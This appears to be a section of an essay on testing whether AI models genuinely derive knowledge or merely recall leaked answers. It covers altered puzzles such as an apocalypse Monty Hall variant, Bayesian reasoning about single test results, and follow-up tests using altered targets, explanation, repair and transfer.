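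Collins and Thorne tested models on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models recommended swapping, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, although all ten people whose answers the researchers counted did.

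The comparison behind this striking contrast has several problems. Collins and Thorne received 14 human answers and excluded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. They had explained the original puzzle to the participants beforehand, which may have drawn attention to what was new. The question also omits what the contestant wants, so swapping is a defensible answer. Collins and Thorne could have asked each model whether a goat is worth more than a car after an apocalypse. This simple check would have separated models that lacked the relevant knowledge from models that had it but failed to use it.

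Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass because people will have discussed the puzzle in print by then. They cite a 2023 version with glass doors. ChatGPT missed the significance of the glass at first, but answered correctly a year or so later. Leakage is a reasonable explanation for that improvement, but Collins then tried another version, in which the doors were solid and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how. The obvious explanation is that the model had learned something more general than the answer to one puzzle. To find out whether models improve only by reading about each puzzle, a tester could write new variants every year, keep them private, and see whether newer models do better on them.

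In a second paper, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested models on Collins's own subject. They asked a panel of models to write an article about a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy black hole in this way. These are serious failures in a scientific adviser. But the prompt didn't ask the models to check the claim, and the paper doesn't report how physicists responded to the same request.

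The same team built two custom versions of ChatGPT, each from ten fringe papers. Physicists gave the custom version's answers on gravitational waves no more than 2 out of 10, compared with 6 to 10 for ordinary ChatGPT. Since the team had instructed the custom versions to treat the fringe papers as authoritative, the low scores show how easily someone can make a model mislead people. They provide little evidence about whether the model could have identified the papers as fringe without that instruction.

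*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) is more optimistic. Its title suggests that models may pick up some of a field's judgement from the records its institutions leave behind. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) makes the more basic argument that models can have tacit knowledge in a technical sense taken from the philosopher Martin Davies. In this sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it works as the rule describes and causes its behaviour, even though the rule isn't written anywhere in the system. A model could meet this definition without belonging to any community, so Budding's argument doesn't refute Collins.

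Recent achievements are a bigger problem for Collins. Collins and Thorne write that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing, but AI systems have now settled open conjectures, whose answers were not in print. Collins and Thorne do allow for contributions in fields where experts agree almost completely on assumptions and methods, and mathematics could count as one. But this exception now has to account for a lot of results. Their argument is more convincing for knowledge that people pass on while working together in a laboratory, such as whose measurements to trust. They also suggest that a model might one day join a group of experts and learn from their conversation. A tester could try a modest version of this now by giving one set of agents a laboratory's papers and another set the same papers plus recordings of the laboratory's meetings.

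### How much one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a tester should learn from a single result. Suppose that before the test there is a 0.3 chance that the agent can derive the target. An agent that can derive it has a 0.7 chance of succeeding in the test. One that can't may still succeed through leakage, with a probability g. After a success, the chance that the agent can derive the target is

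(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × g)

and after a failure it is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − g))

| | g = 0.35 | g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| After a failure | 0.17 | 0.12 |

If a lot of information about the target has leaked, an agent that succeeds is still slightly more likely than not to be unable to derive it. The same success is much more convincing when the tester reduces leakage, for example by using a vintage model, which is trained only on material from before the technology existed. Lucky guesses and blind search also add to g, the chance that an agent succeeds without being able to derive the target, so a tester who allows hundreds of attempts can undo the benefit of a clean training set.

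Failure lowers the estimate in both columns but doesn't bring it close to zero, because a capable agent fails 30% of the time. Bad tools or a short deadline make failure less informative. If they reduce a capable agent's success rate to 40%, a failure with little leakage lowers the estimate only from 0.3 to 0.21.

The starting estimate also has a large effect. For a feat as difficult as deriving general relativity, a tester might start at 0.05. A success with little leakage would then raise the estimate to only 0.42, so the tester should investigate further after one good result.

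A second success on the same target rules out luck much better than it rules out memory, because an agent that remembered the answer once will probably remember it again. A more useful test changes the task so that memory and derivation lead to different results. Suppose the estimated probability that an agent is capable is 0.46, and the agent then tries an altered target that 60% of capable agents would manage but only 10% of the others. A success would raise the estimate to 0.84, and a failure would lower it to 0.28.

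### Follow-up tests

Four kinds of follow-up can help explain a success. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation were true, though more than one explanation will often apply to a real agent.

| How the agent succeeded | Altered target | Explaining a part | Repairing a fault | Transfer to a new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the answer | Gives the old answer | Good if the explanation was in print | Poor if the fault is new | Poor |
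| Searched by trial and error | Succeeds after another search | Poor | Slow | Has to start again |
| Copied a working example | Poor if the change affects a copied feature | Poor | Restores the original arrangement | Poor |
| Worked it out from principles | Good | Good | Quick | Often good |

**Altered targets** change the problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. Collins and Thorne quote an example by Nikhil Anand, who changed Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat in a box with a radioactive source. He told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead and asked for the probability that it was alive. The model answered 50%. That model is now very old, but the method still works for newer ones. A new case can also show which of two rules a system uses. In Budding's example, a network that recognises cats and dogs might use either their ears or their pupils, and nobody can tell which until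 they test it on a dog with a cat's pupils. The altered problem should be about as hard as the original and have one clear answer, which testers can check by trying it on people first.

**Explaining a part** means saying why it is there and what would happen without it. *Grading the Unspoken* (2026) grades answers in quantum field theory and string theory on a five-level scale, which runs from getting the statement right, through reconstructing steps that physicists usually leave out, to adding further insight. A prediction is better evidence than a fluent explanation, because the agent may have read the explanation somewhere. Someone who can't explain a part may still be highly skilled, like Polanyi's cyclist, so this follow-up tests understanding rather than know-how.

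In a **repair** test, the tester introduces a fault into a working copy and asks the builder to fix it. With the laser, the tester could replace the short wire with a long one. A builder who understood inductance would suspect the wire fairly soon. One who had only copied the machine might compare it with a photograph and put the short wire back, so the tester should remove the original and any pictures of it. Recording what the builder tried first also helps, because anyone can eventually find the fault by replacing every part.

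**Transfer** means applying the same principle to a problem that looks different. A participant who had understood the wheel could explain why a figure skater spins faster with folded arms. Success is strong evidence of understanding if the participant hasn't seen the new problem before, but failure is weak evidence against it, because people who understand a principle often don't notice that it applies.

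Researchers can sometimes also look for the explanation inside an AI model. Budding describes work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then gave directions to the tower that went past the Brandenburg Gate. The edited fact was therefore connected to other things the model could say about Berlin, which is some evidence that the model had not just stored a sentence. Nobody can yet do this for something as complicated as the design of a whole program.

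To explain a failure, testers can supply one missing thing at a time and let the agent, or a similar one, try again. They might provide better materials, another month, an expert to do the manual work or a colleague to talk to. If extra time is enough, the agent probably already had what it needed to work out the rest. If nothing helps except step-by-step instructions, as with Strassen's method, the agent was probably missing the key idea. Each new attempt gives the agent more practice, so testers need a comparison group that tries again with no extra help.
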